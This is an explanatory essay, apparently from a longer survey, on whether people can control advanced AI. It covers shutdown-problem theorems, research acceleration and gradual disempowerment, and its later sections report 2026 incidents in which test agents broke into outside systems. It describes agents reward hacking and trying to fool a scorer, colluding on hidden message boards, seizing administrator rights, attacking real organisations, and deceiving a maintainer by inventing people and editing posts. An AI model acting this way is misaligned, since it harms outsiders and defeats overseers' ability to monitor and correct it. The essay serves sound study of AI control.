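Kokotajlo, LeCun, and Davidson and his colleagues object to control by the wrong people rather than to human control itself. Most of their worries would disappear if the institutions controlling AI were fair, competent and answerable to everyone, so the remedy is to change who has control. Sutton's claim that humanity isn't entitled to control the future would apply even to such institutions. Schwitzgebel's objection would too, since a democracy can own slaves, but it concerns only AI systems that are persons and gives no reason to stop controlling the others.

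Hinton's objection would also remain, but it is mainly about whether control is possible. A fair institution could be as helpless against a superintelligence as a reckless company. Even if he is right that people cannot keep control of systems much more intelligent than they are, they can still avoid building them.

Confusing the two kinds of objection can lead to bad remedies. Someone afraid of a dictator with obedient AI might prefer AI that no human could command. That would stop the dictator, but nobody could correct the AI if it went wrong. Someone afraid of uncontrollable AI might want a single government project to take charge of it, which would make a coup easier. Shared and accountable control reduces both dangers, but only if the people who share it understand the AI systems well enough to make their own decisions.

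## Whether people can control systems more capable than themselves

Hinton's point about babies and their mothers is only weak evidence that people could not control a superintelligence, because nobody has built one and tried to control it. Researchers have looked for better evidence in the theory of computation, decision theory, the economics of research and the history of how people adopt machines. A few conclude that control is impossible, while more think that it is possible but hard, or that people will gradually give it up.

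### Checking programs for harm

The boldest claim comes from computability theory, the study of which problems computers can solve. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no program could reliably determine whether a superintelligent system was about to harm people.

Their proof relies on the halting problem. Some programs finish, and others run forever. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can take every possible program and input and always work out correctly whether that program will finish. Running the program and waiting does not settle the matter, because a program that is still going after a year might finish tomorrow. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would solve this problem:

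1. Suppose there is a checker that, given any program and any input, always answers correctly whether running the program on that input would harm people.
2. Choose any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* finishes, does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm harms people if *T* finishes, and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.
4. The checker's answer for HaltHarm therefore reveals whether *T* finishes.
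5. This works for every *T* and *I*, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can, so the checker cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, so containing it in this sense would require an algorithm that can determine whether any given program would harm people, which is impossible.

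The proof is valid, but it doesn't depend on the system being intelligent. The same argument shows that no checker can vet every possible phone app, yet people use their phones without catastrophe. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this, but doubt that such "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligence, because systems that learn are harder to predict. They may be right, but that is a separate argument, which the proof does not support.

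The proof rules out a checker that is right about every program. People can still prove that some programs are harmless, such as one that adds two numbers, displays the answer and stops. They can also build a checker that blocks every program it can't prove harmless. This checker would block some harmless programs too, which would make AI less useful but no less safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard containment would be, but the example also shows the limit of their proof. A busy beaver is a program that writes the most symbols possible for its size before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2016 the best candidate with five internal states was a program that runs for 47,176,870 steps. Nobody knew whether it was a busy beaver, because nobody knew whether about 40 other programs of that size would ever stop. In 2024 an online group of researchers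 and amateurs settled the question with a computer-checked proof. So people can sometimes settle a particular case even though no method settles them all. But this one took 35 years from the discovery of the candidate, even though the program is small enough to fit on a postcard.

Engineers use formal verification to prove that some software meets its specification. Alfonseca and colleagues say this works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a system so restricted could not help with epidemics or climate change. If so, the important question is whether a system restricted enough to verify would still be worth having.

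David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, think people can control systems more capable than themselves. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), they propose combining a world model, which describes mathematically how a system's actions affect its surroundings, with a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then has to prove that the system meets the specification in that model, or at least establish an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

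For example, engineers might ask a very capable AI system to design a small program for balancing supply and demand on a power grid. They would need a proof that the program keeps the grid within safe limits under any demand up to a stated level, but they would not need to understand the AI system itself. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so people could use a simple checker they trust to vet the work of a system far more capable than they are. This is probably the best reason to think that a less intelligent party may sometimes be able to control a more intelligent one.

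However, a proof about a model protects people only as far as the model is accurate. Engineers have good models of power grids, but nobody has a comparable model of how voters respond to an advertisement or how a new molecule affects every organ in the body. The specification is also hard to write, for the same reason that an AI system's goal is hard to write. Such guarantees therefore look much more promising for well-understood machinery than for an AI agent that runs a company.

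The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more broadly in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people could never fully control advanced AI. He accepts that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues applies only to arbitrary programs, but he offers other arguments. One is a paradox. If somebody orders a perfectly obedient system to disobey, it fails to follow the order whatever it does. This shows that no system can follow every conceivable order, but people only need a system to follow the orders that matter, such as "stop".

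Yampolskiy's practical arguments are stronger. He thinks people cannot fully explain, predict or verify what a very capable system will do, and that an isolated computer is unlikely to contain it for long. He also distinguishes kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally might stop in the middle of a motorway. A car that works out what the passenger wants is safer, but it takes over part of the decision. This trade-off is real, but it does not make control impossible, since people accept it whenever they hire an expert and can still dismiss the expert.

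### Designing a system that accepts shutdown

The off-switch game showed that a system could have a reason to accept shutdown if it was uncertain what people wanted. But a system might be confident in the wrong goal, and people would still need it to accept shutdown. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and three colleagues described what this would require. The system should let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and should not deceive or manipulate them. It should also repair safety measures that break, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

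The obvious approach is to reward the system for shutting down, but the size of the reward is hard to choose. Suppose finishing a job is worth 100 points to a system. If shutting down is worth 90, the system gains by stopping people from pressing the shutdown button. If shutting down is worth 110, it gains by pressing the button itself or by behaving badly enough that somebody else does. Only a reward of exactly 100 leaves it indifferent, and if the value of the job then rises to 101, the system has a reason to resist again.

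Designers could automatically adjust the reward for shutting down so that it always matched what the system expected to gain by continuing. Soares and colleagues found that a system made indifferent to its shutdown button in this way would have no reason to keep the button working. If the quickest way to finish the job involved cutting the button's wire, the system would cut it. It might also build other systems that had no button.

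In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley showed that the difficulty affects a wider class of agents. He proves that, under some ordinary-looking conditions, an agent that prefers outcomes in which nobody presses the shutdown button will try to prevent people from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get them to press it. Agents that distinguish between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. A patient agent will also accept a loss now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the larger the loss it will accept. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, points out that the properties that make an agent useful can therefore give it more reason to manipulate the button.

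Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that these theorems do not show that people would struggle to shut down an AI system that was about to cause a catastrophe. He compares an AI agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The agent might likewise prefer to keep working until somebody asked it to stop. It would learn from the request that people expected something bad to happen, and if it cared at all about their wishes, it would have a reason to comply. One of Thornley's conditions is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the effects of doing so. Thorstad says an agent that wanted to respect people's wishes would probably not meet this condition once they had asked it to stop.

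Thorstad makes a similar reply to an argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assumed that training leaves an agent equally likely to end up with any of the goals that would have performed perfectly in training. They argued that in a new situation with many ways to carry on and only one way to shut down, most of those goals favour carrying on. He objects that today's systems learn general concepts. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds, about related theorems, that what an agent would do under most variations of its goals is weak evidence of what it will actually do.

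These are good objections to treating the theorems as forecasts. But Thorstad's reply relies on the agent caring to some extent about people's wishes, and developers can't yet verify that it does. The theorems are more useful as a guide for designers. An agent that leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, so designers can look for a condition that they could safely train it to violate.

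In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) drops the condition that preferences be complete. If an agent with complete preferences has no preference between two options, even a slight improvement to one will make the agent prefer it. People's preferences don't always work this way. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though she prefers mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between any two futures in which they run for different lengths of time, however much better one of them is. They would still have preferences between futures of the same length, and those preferences would make them useful.

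Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 50% chance of an early shutdown. It can cut this to 10% by interfering, which uses up the effort of making one paperclip:

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 100 | 50% | 55 |
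| Interfere | 9 | 99 | 10% | 90 |

An ordinary agent would interfere, because it expects 90 paperclips on average if it does and 55 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent ignores the chance of early shutdown and compares only futures of the same length. Leaving the button alone gives it 10 paperclips instead of 9 if it is shut down early, and 100 instead of 99 if it is shut down later, so it does not interfere. It behaves as if it were certain that nothing it did could affect when it was shut down. The design therefore works even if developers have given the agent a useless or harmful goal.

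To train such an agent, developers would give it less reward for repeatedly choosing futures of the same length, and keep it from seeing or remembering its earlier choices. The agent would then learn to choose between lengths at random. This has worked with simple agents in small simulated worlds, but it is less certain how well it would work with frontier models. An agent with gaps in its preferences might also have a reason to fill them, since others could exploit it through a series of bad trades. Thornley answers that such an agent can protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it.

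Thorstad's main complaint is that the design makes agents less useful. In one simulated game, an agent has two moves to collect coins and can gain three more moves by reaching a button that extends the game. An ordinary agent often learns to extend the game to collect every coin, while Thornley's agent chooses at random between a short game and a long one. The more coins a longer game offers, the more this agent misses. This is a drawback for an agent whose job includes keeping itself running. But people would struggle to stop an agent that prolongs its own operation whenever it could get more done, so some of this loss seems unavoidable.

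*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also uses incomplete preferences, and it makes obeying a shutdown instruction infinitely more important than any task. A large enough task could outweigh a finite penalty for disobeying. An infinite penalty prevents this, but the system might then neglect its work to remove the tiniest chance of disobeying.

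None of these designs completely solves the problem that Soares and colleagues posed. Thornley presents his as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to align an agent and to make it averse to resisting shutdown. It addresses shutting the agent down, but not correcting its goals or getting it to repair its safeguards. Still, nobody has proved that a capable agent cannot also be willing to stop.

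### Keeping up with faster research

Designing and testing safeguards takes time, and people might have less of it if AI systems did most AI research. New models could then arrive faster than people could test them, and people might not understand how earlier models had designed them.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic had its own models rate how much Claude contributed, so the figure needs an independent check. The company did not find a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

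These two findings are compatible. Suppose a research project consists of steps that have to be done one after another, and AI makes 26% of the work instantaneous. The remaining 74% takes as long as before, so the project goes only 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to do half the work instantly. Real research is messier, but the calculation shows how the steps AI doesn't speed up can limit the whole project.

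In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or more computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Even if AI could do all the research, progress might not keep accelerating, because ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

In their basic model, better algorithms affect the rate of further improvement in two ways. They change how hard the next discovery is, and they make AI systems more capable, which helps those systems do research. Each effect has an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Acceleration sustains itself if

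*e*₁ + *e*₂ × *e*₃ > 1.

Here *e*₁ is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of improvement, *e*₂ is the effect of more capable AI on that rate, and *e*₃ is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability. If *e*₁ is 0.4, *e*₂ is 0.8 and *e*₃ is 0.5, the total is 0.4 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.8, so the percentage growth rate falls as algorithms improve. If AI became more useful to researchers and *e*₂ rose to 1.4, the total would be 0.4 + (1.4 × 0.5) = 1.1, and growth would speed up by itself.

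Cunningham and colleagues estimate from real data that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since the launch of coding agents is 9%, so they conclude that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, though the feedback has been getting stronger. The estimate is very uncertain because it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Shortages of good data, human judgment or computing power for experiments could weaken the feedback later.

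Fast progress would not show that the threshold had been crossed. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares the process to an epidemic, with a reproduction number

*R* = *χa*/*σ*.

In this formula, *a* is how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity, *χ* is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and gets into the next system, and *σ* is how quickly further progress becomes harder. If *R* is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. People watching only benchmark scores could miss *R* rising above 1, because a company could progress quickly with *R* below 1 by spending heavily, or slowly at first with *R* above 1. Companies that learn from each other could also push *R* above 1 together even if none would alone. But *R* could fall below 1 again as the easier discoveries ran out.

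People could lose control of AI research well before it reached this threshold. A team that reviews 20 proposed changes a day cannot properly review 2,000, even if the number never rises again. Conitzer expects that people might keep approving steps they no longer understood because the AI argued that the steps were safe. Many researchers hope that AI systems could align their successors. Conitzer welcomes some help with this but calls leaving alignment entirely to AI a contradiction in terms, because building the system that took over the work would itself be alignment work, the last that people did. They would have to get it right without being able to fix it later.

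People can still partly choose how fast AI research moves. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between AI being able to do research and companies letting it, since regulation could keep people involved. A developer could require people to finish testing each model before it helped build the next one. This would preserve human control but slow research, and it would be easier if rivals did the same.

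### Gradual disempowerment

Even if AI progress stayed slow and every system obeyed its users, people might still lose control. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to repeat them. The argument has five steps:

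1. AI systems become better or cheaper than people at most of the work that these institutions need.
2. Each company, government or other organisation gains by replacing people with AI, and those that hold back fall behind.
3. As institutions depend less on people, people lose the power to influence them by withholding their work, money or cooperation.
4. The institutions increasingly pursue growth, influence or security in ways that do little for most people.
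5. Their effects reinforce each other until people can no longer change direction.

Wages would make up a shrinking share of income. People would have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what people wanted, and more of the economy might consist of AI-run businesses supplying each other. Shareholders might do well for a time, but they would probably leave their decisions to AI as well, because those who made their own decisions would earn less.

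Culture depends on people to create and pass on stories, beliefs and customs. A belief that ruined the lives of everyone who held it would tend to die out with them. If AI systems wrote most of what people read and took part in many of their conversations, ideas could spread among AI systems or hold people's attention without doing people any good. They could also change faster than people could learn which ones were harmful.

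Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that relies on AI to countries that live on oil money. A government that can sell oil has less reason to educate its citizens and listen to them than one that needs their taxes. With AI, a government could also do without most of its officials, police and soldiers. Strikes and refusals to obey orders would no longer restrain it, as in an AI-enabled coup. Elections might continue, but voters would have little power to make anyone respect the result.

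People normally use one of these institutions to correct another, for instance when voters regulate companies or journalists expose officials. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these corrections would fail together. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence politicians, and culture produced by AI could persuade people that the changes were good for them. All of this could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power.

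The argument is more convincing about why organisations would replace people than about why people could never reverse the change. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating to AI does not permanently disempower people if they keep real decision rights, alternatives to the AI systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Oil also affects countries differently. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive when a government needs taxes less, although Norway still needs its people to run the country.

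### The case for AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest opposing case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that its effects will take decades to unfold. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant. Their view is close to what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, which holds that AI will take over much human work without overturning the existing economic and political order, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have plenty of work left.

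Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish new AI methods from useful products and from people's adoption of those products. Methods can improve quickly while adoption remains slow. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because they had to change their layouts, organisation and worker training. Organisations are especially slow to adopt AI where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in a hospital study. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That survey predates most AI agents, so it is a poor guide to how much people use AI in 2026.

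A further limit is that much useful knowledge comes only from experience. Developers of self-driving cars spent many years testing them on real roads because a serious mistake could kill somebody. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own technology in a post that Conitzer quotes, saying that greater intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward.

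Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that engineers have many ways to control an AI system between approving its every action and trusting it completely. They can give it only the access it needs for a task, monitor it for unusual behaviour, and use circuit breakers that stop it when it passes a limit. They can also audit its work and prove that its most important parts meet their specifications. A crane is much stronger than its operator, but the operator controls it. Factory workers now do less physical work and spend more of their time programming, monitoring and repairing machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar shift with AI, in which controlling it becomes a growing share of human work.

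Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses will want this control because systems people cannot control are of little use. An AI system would normally have to prove reliable at less important decisions before a company let it make important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a system might behave well in tests and badly afterwards, but treat this as an engineering problem that developers can study and reduce. They also prefer defences that do not depend on the model's goals, such as better computer security, because these work against human attackers too.

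Their last main argument is that a system is dangerous because of its power, meaning its ability to change the world, and that intelligence is only one source of power. People today are far more powerful than their ancestors of 10,000 years ago because they have better tools, knowledge and institutions, even though their brains are much the same. A future AI system should therefore be compared with organisations of people who have AI tools of their own, rather than with an unaided person. Some tasks may also leave little room for improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, because so much of the outcome depends on chance.

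### What divides the two sides

The argument that adoption will be slow is a good reply to people who expect a superintelligence to take over within months. It is a weaker reply to Kulveit and colleagues, because the gradual disempowerment they describe could take decades, and slow adoption would delay it without changing its direction. The delay would help only if institutions used the time to adapt.

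One factual disagreement is whether people will remain necessary. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will eventually do nearly everything institutions need, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge of directing and checking it. But companies could save money by automating that supervision too. The comparison with factories will fail if they automate it as readily as other work, but will be much stronger if customers, insurers or regulators insist on human supervisors who can intervene.

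The two sides also disagree about where adoption will be slow. Hospitals and electricity companies face strict rules, but frontier developers can use a new model for their own research as soon as it exists. If Anthropic's figures are roughly right, Claude's share of the company's research grew very quickly in six months. AI research could therefore change quickly even while doctors' caution slows adoption in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better models still have to be shown to work in the outside world, but that requirement limits what the models do there more than how capable they become.

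People also disagree about whether familiar safeguards will work against AI agents. A crane does not look for gaps in its safety system, but a capable AI agent might find one while pursuing an ordinary task, and a misaligned agent might look for one on purpose. Security engineers' methods are relevant because human attackers also look for gaps, but these engineers have never faced an attacker that is better than they are at nearly everything. Experiments can partly answer how well safeguards work, and developers' tests and the incidents of 2026 provide some evidence.

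The disagreement about how much power intelligence gives is harder to test in advance. A very intelligent system would have only a modest advantage over people with good tools if most important outcomes depend on chance or slow experiments, but it could have a large one if many depend on noticing patterns, planning and coordinating thousands of copies. The advantage may be larger in hacking, where a system can try many approaches in minutes, than in medicine, where it has to wait for patients to respond.

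In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay with several people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research accelerates until people lose control. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that a strong AGI developed and deployed soon would not be a normal technology. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether strong AGI would arrive soon.

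People could also lose control more slowly, even without a strong AGI. One sign would be a lasting fall in workers' share of income, and another would be companies replacing the people who supervise AI with more AI. Klarna tried to take work back from AI, and a third sign would be organisations attempting the same and finding that nobody still knew how to do the work.

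## What tests and incidents show about control today

Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary security engineering to keep AI agents within limits, while others fear that a capable agent would find the gaps in those defences. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that agents being tested had attacked people or organisations outside the test.

All these cases began in cybersecurity evaluations, in which testers give a model hacking exercises to find out how much damage it could do if someone misused it. In a typical exercise, the model must retrieve secret text, called a flag, from a target computer. Testers usually switch off the model's classifiers, separate programs that block hacking and other dangerous uses, to measure everything the model can do. They rely on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain the model.

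An agent that attacks an outsider during such a test might have a goal of its own. It might instead be pursuing its assigned task by means that nobody wanted, or its developer might have left a gap in the sandbox. More than one of these can be true at once. A goal of the agent's own would be the most worrying, because clearer instructions and a better sandbox would not remove it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

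Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into some of the computers that run Hugging Face's live service. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran their own code on 41 machines, obtained passwords and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. They also used systems belonging to customers of two other companies. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its classifiers turned off.

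The behaviour had started in May. During a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to get online, failed, and left a file in a software store that many agents shared. Four days later another agent left a note there, asking any other agent that had a certain file to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, until they were using the store as a message board. By 26 May some agents had got onto the internet, and around then a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access.

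Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed, and staff found that agents had given themselves administrator rights over it. Staff took the store offline, cancelled the agents' passwords and fixed the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, before the leaders in charge of handling incidents understood that the agents were communicating, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

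Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

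Many of these agents had impossible tasks. An ExploitGym exercise requires the agent to exploit one particular weakness in a program, but some of these weaknesses cannot be exploited. OpenAI found 198 exercises that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of all the exercises but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the hacking. But they expected OpenAI's automated scorer to check the record of their actions and reject any flag they had obtained improperly, so hundreds of them began looking for a way to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, however, the scorer did not check how an agent had got its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

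The agents organised themselves. One sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others recruited volunteers for experiments that were likely to ruin the volunteer's own attempt but would help the rest. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the results to be useful and were inclined to help other agents. At least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious.

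### What the agents were pursuing

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. This suggests that the agents had no wish to harm Hugging Face. But they were not simply overzealous in doing their assigned task, because the instructions named the only weakness they could use, and they discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it. They were trying to get a passing score, whereas OpenAI wanted them to attempt the exercise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions misaligned with the goals of the tasks.

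Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI had unknowingly encouraged this during training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. The reward did not distinguish agents that solved a task from agents that cheated, so it could not be used to verify what they were aiming for.

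The incident supports Russell's argument about instrumental goals in his exchange with LeCun, because the agents sought passwords, administrator rights and allies to get a passing score.

The volunteers are harder to explain, since an agent that cares only about its own score has no reason to sacrifice it. The recruiters looked for agents that were running out of time, and told some that they had already ruined their own chances, so the sacrifice may have been small. The agents' training in teamwork may also have made them treat requests from other agents as instructions. METR did not investigate this. It matters because agents that follow their peers would be difficult to control even if each one were harmless by itself.

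### How OpenAI regained control

OpenAI did not stop the attack. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. It did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, after an alert about their activity inside its own research systems. By then, agents had gained administrator rights over part of those systems, in one test by using keys that earlier agents had left behind.

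Once OpenAI understood this, it acted quickly. Within hours, staff had disabled 311 storage areas that the agents used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down everything that used this family of research models, though it found one more version still running on 29 July. (It later paused other training too, and shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra.)

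Staff could apparently have stopped the agents at any point between May and July, but they did not understand what the agents were doing well enough to see that they should. They also failed to correct the agents' behaviour. The early July repairs closed particular gaps, but the agents still had the same aim and found others. Security was poor, but the agents' behaviour made the consequences much worse.

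Even the independent account of the incident has weak points. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agent records that METR examined contained falsified command results. The examples METR found were small tests and were aimed at the scorer, not people, but investigators depend on the same records. The records were also far too long for three people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, read most of them. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident it would have caught them. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details, though METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise.

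### Anthropic's change of mind

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in some of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models had kept their safety training but ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the exercises had left a connection open. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

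Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious runs. In August it discovered a fourth case, from January, that its search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
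| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that everything was simulated |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

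In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had reason to think the targets were simulated. Anthropic later withdrew this judgment and said it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

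The evidence for biased reasoning comes mostly from experiments with Mythos 5. Anthropic edited the record of the original run to make it clearer that the internet was real, then restarted the model from various points in the run. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model individual results from the run, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real, which suggests that Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly when it wasn't in the middle of the task.

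In similar experiments, the internal research model carried on with the attack in most reruns, which makes the earlier case where it stopped look less reassuring.

Anthropic found no sign that any of these models had a goal beyond the exercise, so over-zealous pursuit of an assigned task explains their behavior better than it explains what happened at OpenAI. The incidents also required poor security, since a properly isolated model could not have reached anyone. But the false instructions excuse only what the models did before they found evidence that the instructions were false.

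### The British tests

AISI is a government body that tests frontier models, often before their release. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise across seven models, with their developers' classifiers turned off. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

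In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code and, when somebody challenged it, edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm from any of the 19 actions, but admits that in several cases this was only because individual people were vigilant. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

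AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, and no agent broke out of the sandbox. The security failure was that nobody was monitoring what the agents did online. Some agents had instructions that wrongly implied there was no solution within the rules, and AISI had not told any of them to leave outsiders alone. But some agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly, so apparently impossible tasks are only part of the explanation. The agents were still trying to complete the exercise, which suggests over-zealous pursuit, though in this case it extended to deceiving people.

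Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. This is not a reliable estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

The British case also shows how much a model's behaviour can vary between settings. Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to hide evidence in the company's own four incidents. That assessment did not cover AISI's tests, in which Mythos 5 disguised what it had done. Someone who had seen only Anthropic's records might have concluded that the model acted recklessly but did not try to hide it.

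Hugging Face reported its break-in before OpenAI knew who was responsible, and AISI has no model to sell. This makes it hard to believe that the incidents were a publicity stunt to show how powerful the developers' products were, as some commentators wondered, according to Out-Law. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones.

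### Evidence that safeguards work

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all stopped their agents once they knew what was happening. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly cite this in support of their view, since most of the remedies were ones they recommend. They could also point out that these were tests, and that the products people use have more protection.

OpenAI later repeated the ExploitGym tests using the instructions and software it supplies with its commercial coding agent. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the exercise fell to less than 1% of its previous level. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. This is good evidence that the classifiers can stop hacking, which they are designed to detect, but weaker evidence that they can stop other kinds of harm. A more general safeguard,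 which checks an agent's actions before they take effect, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's.

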